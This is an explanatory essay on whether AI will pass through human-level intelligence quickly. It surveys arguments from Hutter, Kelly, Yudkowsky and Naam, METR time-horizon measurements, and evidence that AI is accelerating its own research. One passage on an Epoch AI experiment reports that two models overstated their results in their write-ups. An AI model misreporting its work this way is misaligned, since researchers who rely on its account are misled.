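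Hutter also considered whether intelligence has a ceiling. He and a colleague had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it on a scale from zero to one. At the top is an ideal agent called AIXI, which no real computer could run. On this scale intelligence cannot explode, since machines can only get closer to the ideal. A different scale can make the same progress look infinite. If *I* is a chess program's score, approaching one as it nears perfect play, then 1/(1 − *I*) goes to infinity, although the program is only getting slightly better at chess. Vinge's line depends on how far humans are below the ceiling. Hutter doubted that they are close to it, but he could not rule it out. If they are, machines could soon be far faster than people without ever becoming much smarter.

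## Have AI systems passed through human level quickly?

No AI system can yet do the full range of intellectual work as well as a capable person, so nobody knows how long machines will stay at that level. But people have measured how long AI took to improve at individual tasks. In chess and Go, computers took decades to get from beginner level to beyond the best human players. In mathematics, AI systems went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous open problems in about three years.

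### Is there one level to pass?

Kevin Kelly doubts that there is a human level to pass. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do. If he is right, there is no one moment when computers become "as smart as humans". He expected machines to exceed people in many ways, but no single machine to do everything better, just as no machine today outdoes an average person at every physical task.

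However, comparing two minds doesn't always require a single scale. If a machine is at least as good as people at every intellectual task and better at some, it is more capable overall no matter how anyone weights the tasks. The terms "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" are therefore still meaningful, even if nobody can rank some minds, such as a squirrel's and an octopus's, against each other.

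Kelly's objection is a stronger challenge to the word "briefly". Suppose a machine passes people at mathematics in 2026 and at running a project in 2032. One person could say the machine took six years to pass through human level. Another could say it was never at human level, because until 2032 it was worse at something important, and by then it was far better at mathematics.

The results from 2026 are very uneven. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November, also with the help of AI.

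Yet the best models still fail at most ordinary freelance jobs, though they have improved fast. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025.

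Models also make mistakes that people rarely make. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly different versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Most of the errors were in visual perception. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general.

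The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thinks that even AI's mathematical results leave out the most important part of the work. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his explanation transformed algebra. Klainerman believes that AI can produce proofs like Abel's but has not shown that it can invent theories like Galois's. He called it irresponsible of Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, to predict that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. If Klainerman is right, AI hasn't yet reached human level even in the field where it looks strongest.

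### How wide is the human range?

The human range is the span of performance between a weak or novice human and the best human. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that it is narrow. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, he said, a village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point because their brains have nearly the same design, though people think of them as opposite extremes. A steadily improving machine would therefore seem stupid for a long time and then pass one soon after the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), comparing AI to a train that probably won't stop, or even slow down, at Humanville Station. His chart of intelligence as a single line is the one Kelly attacked.

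Progress on individual tasks doesn't fit this argument well. Around 2020 the research group AI Impacts studied how long machines had taken to cross the human range in several tasks. In chess, they took about 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman play. In Go, they took at least 30 years, ending in 2017. Machines improved much faster at image classification, going from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

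The difference between a novice and a grandmaster is largely practice, and a novice may have as good a brain as a grandmaster. These figures therefore don't refute Yudkowsky, who was comparing brains. They do show that similar brains can produce very different performance, and that a machine may need decades to cover the difference. Chess alone would have given little reason to expect computers to pass through human level "briefly".

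AI systems have passed through human level faster in more recent cases. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who pointed out that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, while in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

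ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup.

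Eight months is far shorter than the 49 years for chess, but the chess period ended with superhuman play, whereas a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 means only that a model can solve what people can solve. The difference between the two setups also suggests that part of the ability depends on the software around the model.

### How long a task can AI complete?

Kelly complained in 2017 that he could find no evidence of AI doubling in power at regular intervals, partly because nobody had a way to measure it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since found a way to measure it for a limited kind of work. Its measure, the time horizon, is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a system completes half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

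The time horizon of the best models was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month of 160 hours is about 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours, so at that rate models would reach it in roughly nine months, in the late summer of 2027. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take another 13 months.

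This rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27-hour figure were wrong by that much, the month-long horizon would arrive about four months earlier or later.

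A doubling in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them half an hour. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from two minutes to half an hour, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Some of the early progress was easier than it looked, but this isn't a reason to expect a slowdown now.

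A larger problem is that the longest horizons come from tasks with checkable answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system with a month-long horizon might therefore be unable to replace an employee for a month.

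Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested how close models are to doing its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard for an employee.

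### Is AI speeding up its own improvement?

According to the argument from self-improvement, AI progress will accelerate as machines take over AI research. Some of the best evidence on how much of that work they can do comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

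The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over a period of months. The mix of tasks also changed in that time, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. OpenAI staff still complained about the agents' research judgment. They said people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the study sampled, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

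*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models can invent a new method, which is harder than completing an assigned task. Researchers had recently published a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had never seen the paper to find an equally good improvement of their own, and let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. The experiment covered a single invention, and both models are already out of date. Newer models, which already knew of the technique, did better but still didn't fully match it.

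AI can speed up research without inventing anything, by writing code and running experiments for human researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

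Figures from OpenAI also show an acceleration. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each one predicts unseen text from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. More computing power or better data could also lower log-perplexity, so the figures don't show that AI caused the acceleration.

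### Two readings of the same year

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks a runaway is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect 2027 to bring a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good at research that a company would rather use it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happened in 2027, the gap between them would be less than a year.

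Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November 2026. The group reasonably treated the surprise as evidence that AI was moving faster than it had thought. But the surprise is also a reason to be cautious about the new dates, since they come partly from the same model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, much of the case for 2027 fails too.

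Others who expect superintelligence soon rely on similar evidence. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because machines can check their results and practise thousands of times in both, but he accepts that current models are less productive because they lack basic human learning abilities.

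The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but doubts that this will lead to runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argued that each improvement is harder to find than the last and needs far more computing power and money. He also argued, in September, that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's report and OpenAI's figures have since undermined that argument, but not the one about rising costs. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, agree that progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of it costs more.

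Naam also thinks that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI, requiring 80% success instead of 50%. The extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure from OpenAI's data, which was about 12 minutes.

The gap is much smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so their horizon on real work must be around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. Some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, a tenfold gap amounts to a year's delay if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and Naam argues that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than that.

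The economist John Quiggin (2026) is more dismissive. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, he compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. Most of the post is his 2005 review of a book by Ray Kurzweil, in which he observed that computing had advanced rapidly while much else had barely changed. For example, he could download a shelf of books in minutes, but a printed one from America still took six weeks to reach him, as it would have in his great-grandfather's time. This is a good reason to doubt that smarter machines would quickly transform everything else. But it has little bearing on how soon machines will pass people at intellectual work, and the review predates what machines did in 2026.

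Noah Smith calls himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion and doubts that the question matters as much as people think. In his introduction to Naam's September post, he wrote that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would probably soon be superhuman in most or all of them. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. On this view, continued progress is enough to take AI through human level quickly.

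All of these forecasts could fail if AI companies slow down. In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to an Ars Technica report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). A long enough pause could keep machines near human level for years, but a two-week one would make very little difference.
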